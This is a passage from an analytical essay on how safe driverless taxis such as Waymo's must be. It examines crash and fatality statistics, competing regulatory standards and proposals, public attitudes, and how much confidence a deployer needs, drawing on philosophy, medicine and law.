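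Waymo also keeps changing its software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its successive totals allow a rough check of whether newer versions are as safe as older ones. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over 170 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) reported the same percentage over 220 million. Subtracting the June total from the latest one leaves roughly 30 injury crashes for April to June 2026, where the human rate would give about 160. The newest versions, taken together, therefore seem to be about as safe as the older ones. This is some reassurance about the company's methods, but a future update could still make the cars less safe.

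### Has Waymo reduced deaths?

Zipper's most serious point was about deaths. Waymo was involved in two fatal crashes in its first 127 million driverless miles. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, proposed simply dividing miles by deaths, which gives one death per 64 million miles. American drivers average about 80 million miles per death, so by this calculation Waymo's cars are deadlier.

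Two crashes cannot support that conclusion. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, two crashes are compatible with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 over the same distance, or 0.19 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The human death rate is about 1.26 per 100 million miles, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 15% to 450% of the human rate.

The division also compares two different quantities. The figure of 80 million is miles driven per death, while Waymo's 64 million is miles driven per involvement in a fatal crash. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, they have driven 200,000 miles per death but only 100,000 miles per involvement, because both cars were in the crash. The Argument estimates that human-driven vehicles travel 56 million miles per involvement in a fatal crash. At that rate, they would have been in about 2.3 fatal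 crashes over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two.

Koopman prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. One of Waymo's two fatal crashes involved seven vehicles and the other three, so Waymo's share is 0.14 plus 0.33, or 0.47 of a death. That is 0.37 per 100 million miles, which is properly comparable to the human rate of 1.26. This measure is better, but it is just as uncertain because it still rests on two crashes.

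Neither crash seems to have begun with a mistake by the Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding driver crashed into a line of cars at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

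A third death happened after the period that Waymo's published data cover. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes how an SUV hit a pedestrian in August and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The taxi detected him from 150 feet away and slowed from 24 miles per hour to about 5, and he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

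That makes three known fatal crashes by early December 2026. The total may be higher, because two other crashes left people in critical condition. According to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles in July, then swerved across the road into a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In November, police in Phoenix began investigating a crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026). The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* identifies that person as the driver of a speeding car that had hit a stationary Waymo.

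Many human drivers in fatal crashes were blameless, so a comparison that reduces Waymo's total to zero because its cars were not at fault would have to exclude those drivers too. Counting every involvement on both sides is simpler, and the IIHS data allow this for similar roads. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with the two that Waymo is known to have been in.

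A fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer such crashes about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 95% standard. Adding the Dallas crash, in which the taxi had almost stopped, nearly doubles that figure to 11%, assuming that Waymo had driven about 295 million miles by then.

The Argument claims that if Waymos have far fewer serious crashes, they will very probably cause fewer deaths too. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that deaths have also fallen by 95%. By Waymo's definition, both of the earlier fatal crashes should be among its three crashes with serious injury or worse. Judging from the IIHS and Waymo figures together, about one in ten such crashes is fatal for human drivers. Two out of three may well be chance, but we would also see that share if the cars avoided most serious crashes and remained exposed to the worst kind, in which someone else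 is speeding.

Waymo also has indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a driver in each with a simulated Waymo. The simulated car avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This study has the weaknesses of any simulation. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and Koopman thinks a clear answer will take around 2 billion miles. At the current 4 million miles a week, that is more than eight years away, but a growing fleet would get there sooner. Nobody has yet shown that these taxis are less deadly than human drivers on the same streets, though it is more likely than not that they are.

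### Failures that averages hide

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had been driving past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a faulty update might be to blame, and Zipper reports that Waymo declined to address the possibility directly. Most cars that pass a stopped school bus hit nobody, so this fault could persist for a long time without affecting the crash rate. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). That fault could also persist for a long time without affecting the crash rate.

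On December 20, 2025, a power cut like the one imagined earlier darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. Jams like this may not show up in a crash rate, just like the stops that got in the way of emergency crews.

The following month, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to 6 before the impact, faster than a human could have done. That may be true, but it concerns only the last second or so. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* points out that children were arriving for school at the time and the collision happened 40 feet from a 15-mile-per-hour zone. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation.

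The same article sorts 78 Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone ran into it from a different direction. The Santa Monica crash was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might plausibly share the blame. Waymo's other possible mistakes came from too much caution, usually from stopping in a bad place. The IIHS figures are consistent with this pattern. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and the data are also consistent with no difference on the second measure.

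One of those bad stops shows a gap in Waymo's own comparison. In October 2025, a routing error sent a taxi onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not equipped to drive, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV pulled out to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo doesn't count this crash because nothing touched its taxi. It has a good reason for this rule, since police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, the comparison will favour them even though it applies the same rule to both.

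After a crash, a driverless car can hurt someone by staying still or by moving. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move because of what happened to its competitor Cruise. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ended up on top of her, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the crash, and its owner, General Motors, later closed it down.

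### Other companies

No other American operator has a comparable record. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major one that volunteers its driverless mileage, so the crash reports provide only limited evidence about the others. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 22% of its reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but these percentages are based on small numbers of crashes on different streets and in different years. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

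Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the middle of March 2026. It also removes the crash descriptions from its reports, so readers can learn little from them. Over the same months, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, reported two. Some of these cars had a safety driver on board. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering.

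A city can therefore rely on a substantial record when deciding whether to admit Waymo, but mostly not when considering one of its competitors. The Argument makes this point against Zipper, who often writes about robotaxis in general. The same point applies equally to anyone who uses Waymo's results to vouch for another company's cars, including the taxi company in the example.

China's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its taxis had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, a total in the same range as Waymo's. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove public posts about driverless car crashes. One failure too large to hide came in early April, when Apollo Go's taxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

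## How safe must the system be?

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but whether they are safe enough depends on the standard. Engineers and regulators use at least four standards, each of which compares the car with something different, so a fleet can meet one and fail another.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is a positive risk balance, which requires a system to cause no more harm overall than the human activity it replaces. In 2017, the German transport ministry's ethics commission adopted a slightly stricter version, under which authorities should not license automated driving unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If it does, they can accept harm that no available technology could prevent. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) report that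 the German car industry has since made this its main measure of acceptable safety.

A car can meet the positive balance standard even if its automated driver is less safe than a human driver. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that have 10% fewer deaths than average only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be even safer with a person driving, but they meet the standard because they are compared with the average car on the road. Cars can also meet the standard regardless of who gets hurt, as long as the total harm falls.

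Industry standards and US regulators instead use the absence of unreasonable risk as their test. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves a lot to judgement. According to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), carmakers usually list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until none is unreasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks, although UL 4600 does consider the risk of the whole vehicle. The US road-safety regulator also tends to work fault by fault, ordering or negotiating a recall when it can connect a pattern of incidents to a particular defect.

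A fleet with no particular defect could therefore pass and still make the roads more dangerous. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars react quickly but miss subtle signs of danger, and nobody can find a defect that would justify a recall. Society tolerates 18-year-old drivers because they are a small share of the traffic and soon improve, but a fleet that drove like them could replace all other drivers.

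Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a careful and competent human driver as its safety standard. The government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is also the legal benchmark for human driving. It is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such people do 5% of the driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else, the average crash rate is 1.45 times the careful drivers' rate. A car that matches the careful drivers would then have 31% fewer crashes than average. The Act also aims for roads to be safer with automated vehicles than they would be without them.

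The statement of safety principles that will spell out what the Act requires is still a draft. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, opened a public consultation on June 17. BIBA (2026), which represents British insurance brokers, said that the consultation would close on September 9 and that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027. Most of the ten draft principles describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. Another is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

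The British government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) says the draft contains no numerical target because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one, and crash totals arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. The government also decided against a standard higher than "careful and competent". It argued that nobody had defined one, that it would go beyond a draft UN regulation, and that the extra requirements would delay the safety benefits. When the previous government consulted on the "careful and competent" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

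An advantage of judging behaviour is that an examiner can fail a car for passing too close to cyclists before it hits one. But the government assumes that cars that drive carefully when examined will also crash less. That assumption is more reliable for human drivers, because someone who handles forty junctions well will probably handle the next one, while a car might do the same and then misread a stop sign held by a construction worker. The standard would also permit a car that drives only as well as a careful person even when it could easily do better, for example because it can see in every direction at once.

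In Britain and some other countries, regulators more generally require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. A company probably has to make a £50,000 change that would prevent one serious injury a year across its fleet, even if its cars are already much safer than human drivers. It probably wouldn't have to if the change cost £500 million. On its own, ALARP would permit a car more dangerous than human drivers if every remaining improvement were too expensive. Koopman and Widen think ALARP is closer to the "absence of unreasonable risk" standard than the names suggest, since regulators applying either one mostly ask whether a company should have reduced a particular risk further.

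The four standards can give different verdicts on the same fleet:

| Fleet, compared with average human drivers | Positive risk balance | No unreasonable risk | Careful and competent driver | As low as reasonably practicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer deaths, no identifiable fault | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Passes if further improvement costs too much |
| 50% fewer deaths, but a fault makes cars run red lights | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails if a fix is affordable |
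| 10% more deaths, no identifiable fault | Fails | May pass | Fails | Passes if further improvement costs too much |
| 90% fewer deaths, but the company skips a cheap improvement | Passes | May fail | Probably passes | Fails |

### Why Koopman wants more than a good average

Koopman would require a fleet to meet several standards at once. To show why a good average is not enough, he imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. In the scenario, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. Koopman expects the public would reject these cars despite the lives saved, and he thinks it would have good reason to.

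The example is persuasive partly because it combines several objections. Far more children die than before, the cars break the law, and all the deaths follow a pattern that engineers could presumably do something about. Koopman calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot". Another of his examples better isolates the question of who bears the risk. About 7,500 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022. If driverless cars tripled that number but protected their passengers perfectly, total deaths could fall by more than 40%, but people too poor to ride in the cars would face three times the risk when walking.

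Counting each pedestrian's death more heavily would not solve the problem, in Koopman's view, because any single score allows a large gain for one group to outweigh a loss to another. He prefers an approach that Herbert Simon called "satisficing", which means setting a threshold for each concern and accepting any design that meets them all. He proposes at least eight:

- **Average harm:** the cars do no more harm than comparable cars with human drivers.
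- **Defensive driving:** they avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, including crashes that someone else starts.
- **Risk transfer:** they do not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
- **Known defects:** they have no unresolved fault of the kind that leads to a recall.
- **Road rules:** they obey them unless there is a good reason not to.
- **Negligence:** they do nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
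- **Industry standards:** the company follows the published standards for safety and security.
- **The whole transport system:** the service does not increase total harm, for example by drawing people away from buses and trains.

This is less demanding than it may look, because a company can stop once it meets a threshold. Koopman would not hold back a fleet that matches comparable human drivers on average to wait for a better average. But some of the thresholds need more work. Waymo's fleet drives as far in a week as someone driving 10,000 miles a year would in 400 years. If a whole fleet lost its licence after a few serious offences, no large fleet would stay licensed for long, so regulators would have to count offences per mile. Koopman acknowledges that this is complicated.

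The last threshold makes the company responsible for how much people travel. If driverless taxis are 20% safer per mile but cheap fares lead people to travel 30% more, deaths rise by 4%. A city has good reason to care about that increase. But the extra trips also benefit the people who take them, and it would be odd to call the car itself unsafe because people travel more.

### Does refusing a lower total cost lives?

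The usual reply to Koopman is in the title of Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026). If a fleet would save 30,000 lives a year, keeping it off the road for a year means 30,000 more deaths. Suppose the fault in Koopman's example takes a month to fix. About 3,300 people would die that month with human drivers, compared with about 830 with the faulty cars, so waiting for the fix would lead to roughly 2,500 more deaths.

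Koopman accepts that his approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first. He also relies heavily on how the public would react to headlines about dead schoolchildren. But people can be furious about a policy that is right, so if refusing the fleet is justified, it must be because of what happens to the children.

But a company seldom has to choose between deploying its whole fleet and deploying nothing. In Koopman's example, it could keep the cars out of school zones until its engineers had fixed the fault, which would protect the children and still save most of the 30,000. Launching without that restriction would be wrong even for someone who cared only about the total number of deaths. A company can therefore often meet his thresholds by changing the operating domain, and so sacrifice far fewer lives than assumed in the reply.

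The reply is much stronger when there is no way to fix or avoid the problem. Then the only choice is between more deaths and fewer deaths that fall on different people, and a fixed safety threshold could lead to thousands more deaths. Whether the threshold is still justified depends on what is fair to the people who would have been safe without the system.

A company whose cars halve the number of deaths should still have to answer for a crash it could have prevented by taking ordinary care, such as when one of them runs a red light and kills someone. Koopman and Widen point out that courts do not excuse drunk drivers for running a red light just because they had driven perfectly for forty years. Holding the company to account for that death does not require taking the rest of its fleet off the road.

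### Ten times safer, and never worse

Some safety campaigners think any standard based on how safely people drive now is too low. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Families for Safe Streets, a US group founded by people whose relatives had died or been seriously injured in crashes, proposed a much higher one in June 2026.

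Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* proposes a "Gain & Guard Rule". Before full commercial deployment, a fleet would have to reduce deaths, injuries and crashes to a tenth of the human rate or less, averaged across its operating domains and weighted by how much it drives in each. The fleet would also have to be no worse than human drivers in any one domain. Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that the average should eventually be 100 times better, which would bring cars closer to the safety of commercial aviation.

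The second requirement prevents a company from using easy miles to make up for dangerous ones. Suppose a fleet does 95% of its driving in dry weather, where it crashes at 3% of the human rate. The other 5% is in heavy rain, where it crashes at 130% of the human rate. If human drivers crash equally often in both, the fleet is almost 11 times safer than they are overall, but it fails the rule because human drivers are safer in the rain.

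Under the framework, a fleet that is less than ten times safer could still operate in stages supervised by a regulator, with thresholds such as twice and four times as safe. In Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a sympathetic review, the transport writer Andrew Miller sees this as a way to let newer companies improve without exposing the whole public to them. Miller and Koopman both contributed to the framework, according to Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026).

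Miller also thinks it is realistic to demand a tenfold improvement because Waymo has already achieved it. Waymo has done so for serious injuries, where a 95% reduction makes it 20 times safer, although the lower end of the confidence interval is a little under seven times. But it falls short for injury crashes overall, where an 82% reduction makes it between five and six times safer, and by the IIHS crash count it is only about three times safer. Nobody can yet say whether it meets the target for deaths. If the rule applies to each measure separately, as its wording suggests, Waymo would not yet qualify for full deployment.

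Holding back a fleet that is already much safer than human drivers allows deaths that the fleet would have prevented. At the current US rate, human drivers kill about 1.26 people every 100 million miles, and a fleet five times safer would kill 0.25. About one more person therefore dies for every 100 million miles that people drive instead of that fleet. Making the fleet ten times safer would save another 0.13 lives over the same distance, so it would take 800 million miles at the higher standard to make up for 100 million miles of human driving during the delay. A strict tenfold rule makes sense only if it pushes companies to make improvements they would otherwise have made much later or not at all. The supervised stages reduce the number of deaths caused by the delay, but only if regulators allow fairly large fleets in them.

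### Measuring "never worse"

Miller's main objection is that the second requirement divides deaths among many operating domains, when they are already too rare for a quick comparison across a whole fleet. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles in each of 20 domains. At the human rate, it would kill an average of 0.06 people per domain, so a single death would make that domain look 16 times deadlier than human driving. Even a fleet that was ten times safer everywhere would have a 12% chance of at least one death across the 20 domains. A domain with no deaths would also be weak evidence of safety, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 94% chance of driving those 5 million miles without one.

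A regulator could easily ban a safe fleet because of one unlucky crash, or wrongly dismiss every death in a small domain as chance. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are even fewer deaths to count.

Miller proposes judging each domain by more common events, including injuries, crashes and insurance claims. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes in 5 million miles, while Waymo's cars would have about 3. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. He also wants regulators to agree in advance on how to divide the domains and how much driving each one needs before its results count. Even crash data would not settle the question in a very small domain. Waymo's early results in Austin, for example, were inconclusive.

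Regulators can also count how often the cars break the law before anyone gets hurt. The same framework recommends reviewing, suspending and eventually withdrawing a company's permission if its cars keep doing so, for example by passing stopped school buses or blocking pedestrian crossings. This would catch some of the faults that Waymo's crash rates did not show. It might also improve public trust. Yoshida and Koopman argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that people who have watched robotaxis drive into floodwater or along tram tracks will not find crash statistics very reassuring.

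The repaired rule would be easier to enforce, but it would not guarantee quite the same thing, because a fleet could avoid most low-speed crashes in a domain and still be worse than human drivers at avoiding the rare high-speed ones that kill people. A limit on unlawful behaviour also doesn't show whether the cars are worse than human drivers unless someone measures how often human drivers break the same laws. The framework would also require companies to show that their cars detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or mobility device, which engineers can test more directly, on a test track.

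### Why people demand more of machines

Many people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, a survey by Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate cars that were four or five times safer, but would broadly accept them only if they were 100 times safer.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tried to find out why. They surveyed 2,000 Americans, 1,745 of whom answered all the key questions. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be for them to ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver whose safety the company had calculated. Everyone also estimated how many accidents would be prevented if all Americans drove the way they themselves did.

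Only 11% of respondents would ride in a driverless car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. People who rated their own driving highly wanted safer cars. Among those who believed they were at least 10% safer than average, the odds of accepting a car 10% safer than the average driver were about a tenth of the odds among people who rated themselves lower.

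Some of this confidence may be justified. If a small minority of drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people are safer than average, as the careful 95% are in the example of drunk and distracted drivers. Still, 66% is probably far too high for the typical driver. The question also didn't let people say they were worse than average. Shariff and colleagues therefore ran a second survey, with 896 people in the analysis, that used ranks instead, such as "safer than 75% of drivers". People who ranked their own driving as safer than the car's were again less willing to ride in it.

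People also preferred human drivers to equally safe machines. In the first survey, this preference was clear when the driver or car was 75% or 90% safer than average. At the 90% level, people who did not think they were that safe themselves had about twice the odds of accepting the human driver as of accepting the car. In the second survey, their odds were more than five times as high for a human driver safer than 90% of drivers as for an equally safe car. The preference mostly disappeared among people who put themselves in that top tenth. A third study tried to correct people's inflated opinion of their own driving, and Shariff and colleagues concluded that such biases are very hard to overcome.

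Worrying about other drivers does not seem to make people much more favourable to AI drivers. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a national survey by the Pew Research Center. People who were more concerned about dangerous driving in their area were less enthusiastic about AI in general. They had a slightly better opinion of AI drivers than that general attitude would suggest, but the two effects almost cancelled out.

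Shariff and colleagues attribute the demand for very safe driverless cars to bias, and overrating one's own driving clearly is a bias. But they asked when people would ride in a driverless car, which is a different question from when a city should allow it. Someone who really does drive better than a driverless taxi has a good reason to drive themselves, but that doesn't justify keeping the taxi from a neighbour who drives badly, whose use of it would make pedestrians safer.

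The preference for a human driver over an equally safe machine is harder to interpret. Some respondents may have disliked the idea of a machine driving them. Others may have doubted that the machine would stay as safe as they were told, which is a reasonable worry when a software update can make a whole fleet less safe overnight.

There are also moral reasons to expect more from a company than from an ordinary driver. A company can often make its cars safer by spending money, and it profits from a risk that falls partly on people who never use the service. These are good reasons to require it to fix known faults, protect pedestrians and other exposed groups, and keep improving its cars beyond the minimum. They are much weaker reasons to ban a fleet that already makes everyone safer, because human drivers would then injure people who would have been unharmed with the fleet on the road.

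## How sure must the deployer be, and who must prove it?

Suppose the directors choose a positive risk balance, measured in deaths, as their standard. They still have to decide how sure they must be that the taxi meets it. They can estimate how likely they are to be wrong, but how much of that risk to accept is partly a moral question.

### Why the answer depends on the stakes

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. People should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, the 95% confidence level in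 RAND's calculation was a choice about which errors to risk. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's statement that the usual levels had no rigid theoretical justification.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought scientists should report a hypothesis's probability instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the moral question of whether to act on it to whoever must decide. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is very probably free of live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would give one of them the wrong answer. Similarly, an engineer who reports an 80% chance that the taxi is safer than human drivers lets the directors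 approve thirty cars and reject three thousand.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. He held that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even this hypothesis, though he considered the problem one of the most serious for his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gave the more practical reply that scientists risk errors when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, all before they have a probability to report. She discusses experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists had to classify borderline tissue samples. Counting those samples as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy could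 leave people exposed to a poison. For any given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and only a better test can reduce both.

The IIHS researchers made a similar choice when they decided which of Waymo's crashes were too minor to count. They published the totals with and without those crashes so that readers can judge the choice, but no one can publish such a comparison for every small decision in a safety case. Jeffrey's division of labour is still good practice, but the directors should remember that the probability they receive already depends on their engineers' views about which mistakes matter most.

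### A simple threshold

Let p be the probability that the taxi is safer than human drivers. If it is safer, deploying it prevents B deaths. If it isn't, deploying it adds H deaths. On average, deployment then prevents pB deaths and adds (1 − p)H. It saves lives overall if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or equivalently if p is greater than H/(H + B).

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, and *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of a cancer before starting chemotherapy.

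Suppose a taxi fleet will drive about 950 million miles, over which human drivers would kill 12 people. If the fleet is as safe as its engineers hope, it will cause 80% fewer deaths, preventing 9.6. If it has a serious undiscovered flaw, it will be twice as deadly as human drivers, adding 12. Deploying it reduces expected deaths only if the probability that it is as safe as hoped exceeds 12/(12 + 9.6), or about 56%.

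This treats a death that the company causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent. Many people think causing harm is worse. If causing a death is twice as bad, H becomes 24 and the threshold rises to 71%. The threshold also determines how much testing the company needs. The last column below shows how far the taxi must drive without a death if the directors start by giving each kind of car a 50% chance.

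| How bad it is to cause a death, compared with failing to prevent one | Confidence needed | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 56% | 10 million |
| Twice as bad | 71% | 40 million |
| Ten times as bad | 93% | 111 million |

In this example, wanting to be 95% sure makes sense only if causing a death is about 15 times as bad as failing to prevent one. A director may think of the 95% requirement as ordinary scientific caution, and probably few people who ask for it have thought about that ratio. The ratio would be hard to defend to the families of people whom human drivers killed in the meantime.

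But "more likely than not" can also be far too weak a standard. If a system has a 90% chance of saving one life and a 10% chance of killing 100 people, the chance of saving the life would have to be about 99% to justify deployment, so nobody should deploy it.

### When the company can wait or turn back

The formula compares deploying now with never deploying. The directors can usually also keep testing and decide later, and doctors have the same option. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 version of the threshold model with two thresholds. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats the patient if it is above the upper one, and orders another test if it is in between.

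The threshold can be much higher if the company has the option to wait. Suppose further testing would show for certain whether the taxi is safe or dangerous, but would use up a tenth of the time in which the fleet could have driven its 950 million miles. If the taxi is safe, launching now saves only 0.96 more lives than waiting, because the company would launch after the test anyway. If the taxi is dangerous, launching now still adds 12 deaths. The threshold is then 12/(12 + 0.96), or 93%, even if causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one.

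This assumes that a company that launches a dangerous fleet will keep it on the road. Suppose instead that operating the cars would reveal the flaw as quickly as further testing would, and that the company would then withdraw them at once. A dangerous fleet would add only 1.2 deaths, and the threshold would fall back to 56%. The directors therefore need much less confidence if they can reverse the launch, because stopping quickly limits the number of deaths, even though it can't undo them.

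Some launches are harder to reverse than they seem. Koopman and Widen point out that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could roll it back. It may also be hard to withdraw a fleet after a city has cut its bus service and residents have sold their cars. But further testing is rarely as informative as in the example. If another year in simulation would teach the company almost nothing, the option to wait is worth little. RAND researchers have also argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many more deaths.

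### When nobody can defend a probability

The formula is also of little use if the directors have no good reason to choose any particular value of p. Jeffrey noted that the leading school of statistics in his day thought this was often true. On that view, no probabilities were justified in such cases, not even equal ones for every hypothesis.

One alternative is the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of launching is 24 deaths and the worst outcome of leaving the driving to people is 12, so under this rule the company should not launch. But the same would be true if the flawed taxi would kill 13 people instead of 24, however unlikely the flaw was. Jeffrey described minimax as extreme pessimism, since it makes sense as a general policy only if nature is trying to do as much harm as possible. He conceded that maximum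 caution is sometimes wise, but he knew of no account of when.

A rough range is often enough. If the engineers can defend only a range of 60% to 80% for p, a director who counts all deaths equally can approve a launch that the company could quickly reverse. A director who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one can't, because that director's threshold of 71% falls inside the range. If the size of the possible harm is as uncertain as its probability, the company can at least limit the harm by keeping the fleet small.

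### What courts require

Courts also have to act on uncertain evidence. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how strong the evidence must be before a court could commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely at his mother's request. The Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary civil dispute, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for some weighty civil cases.

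The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* suggests a probability of just over 50% for preponderance of the evidence, 75% to 80% for clear and convincing evidence, and about 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the standard for conviction from a formula by Kaplan. The formula is the same as the one for the deployment threshold, with wrongful conviction as the harm and rightful conviction as the benefit. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be at least 90% sure of guilt before it convicts.

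The Court chose the intermediate standard. It thought someone facing indefinite confinement should not bear half the risk of error when he had far more to lose than the state. But psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and people who badly needed treatment would go without it. The Court added that doctors and relatives would have many chances to notice and correct a mistaken commitment.

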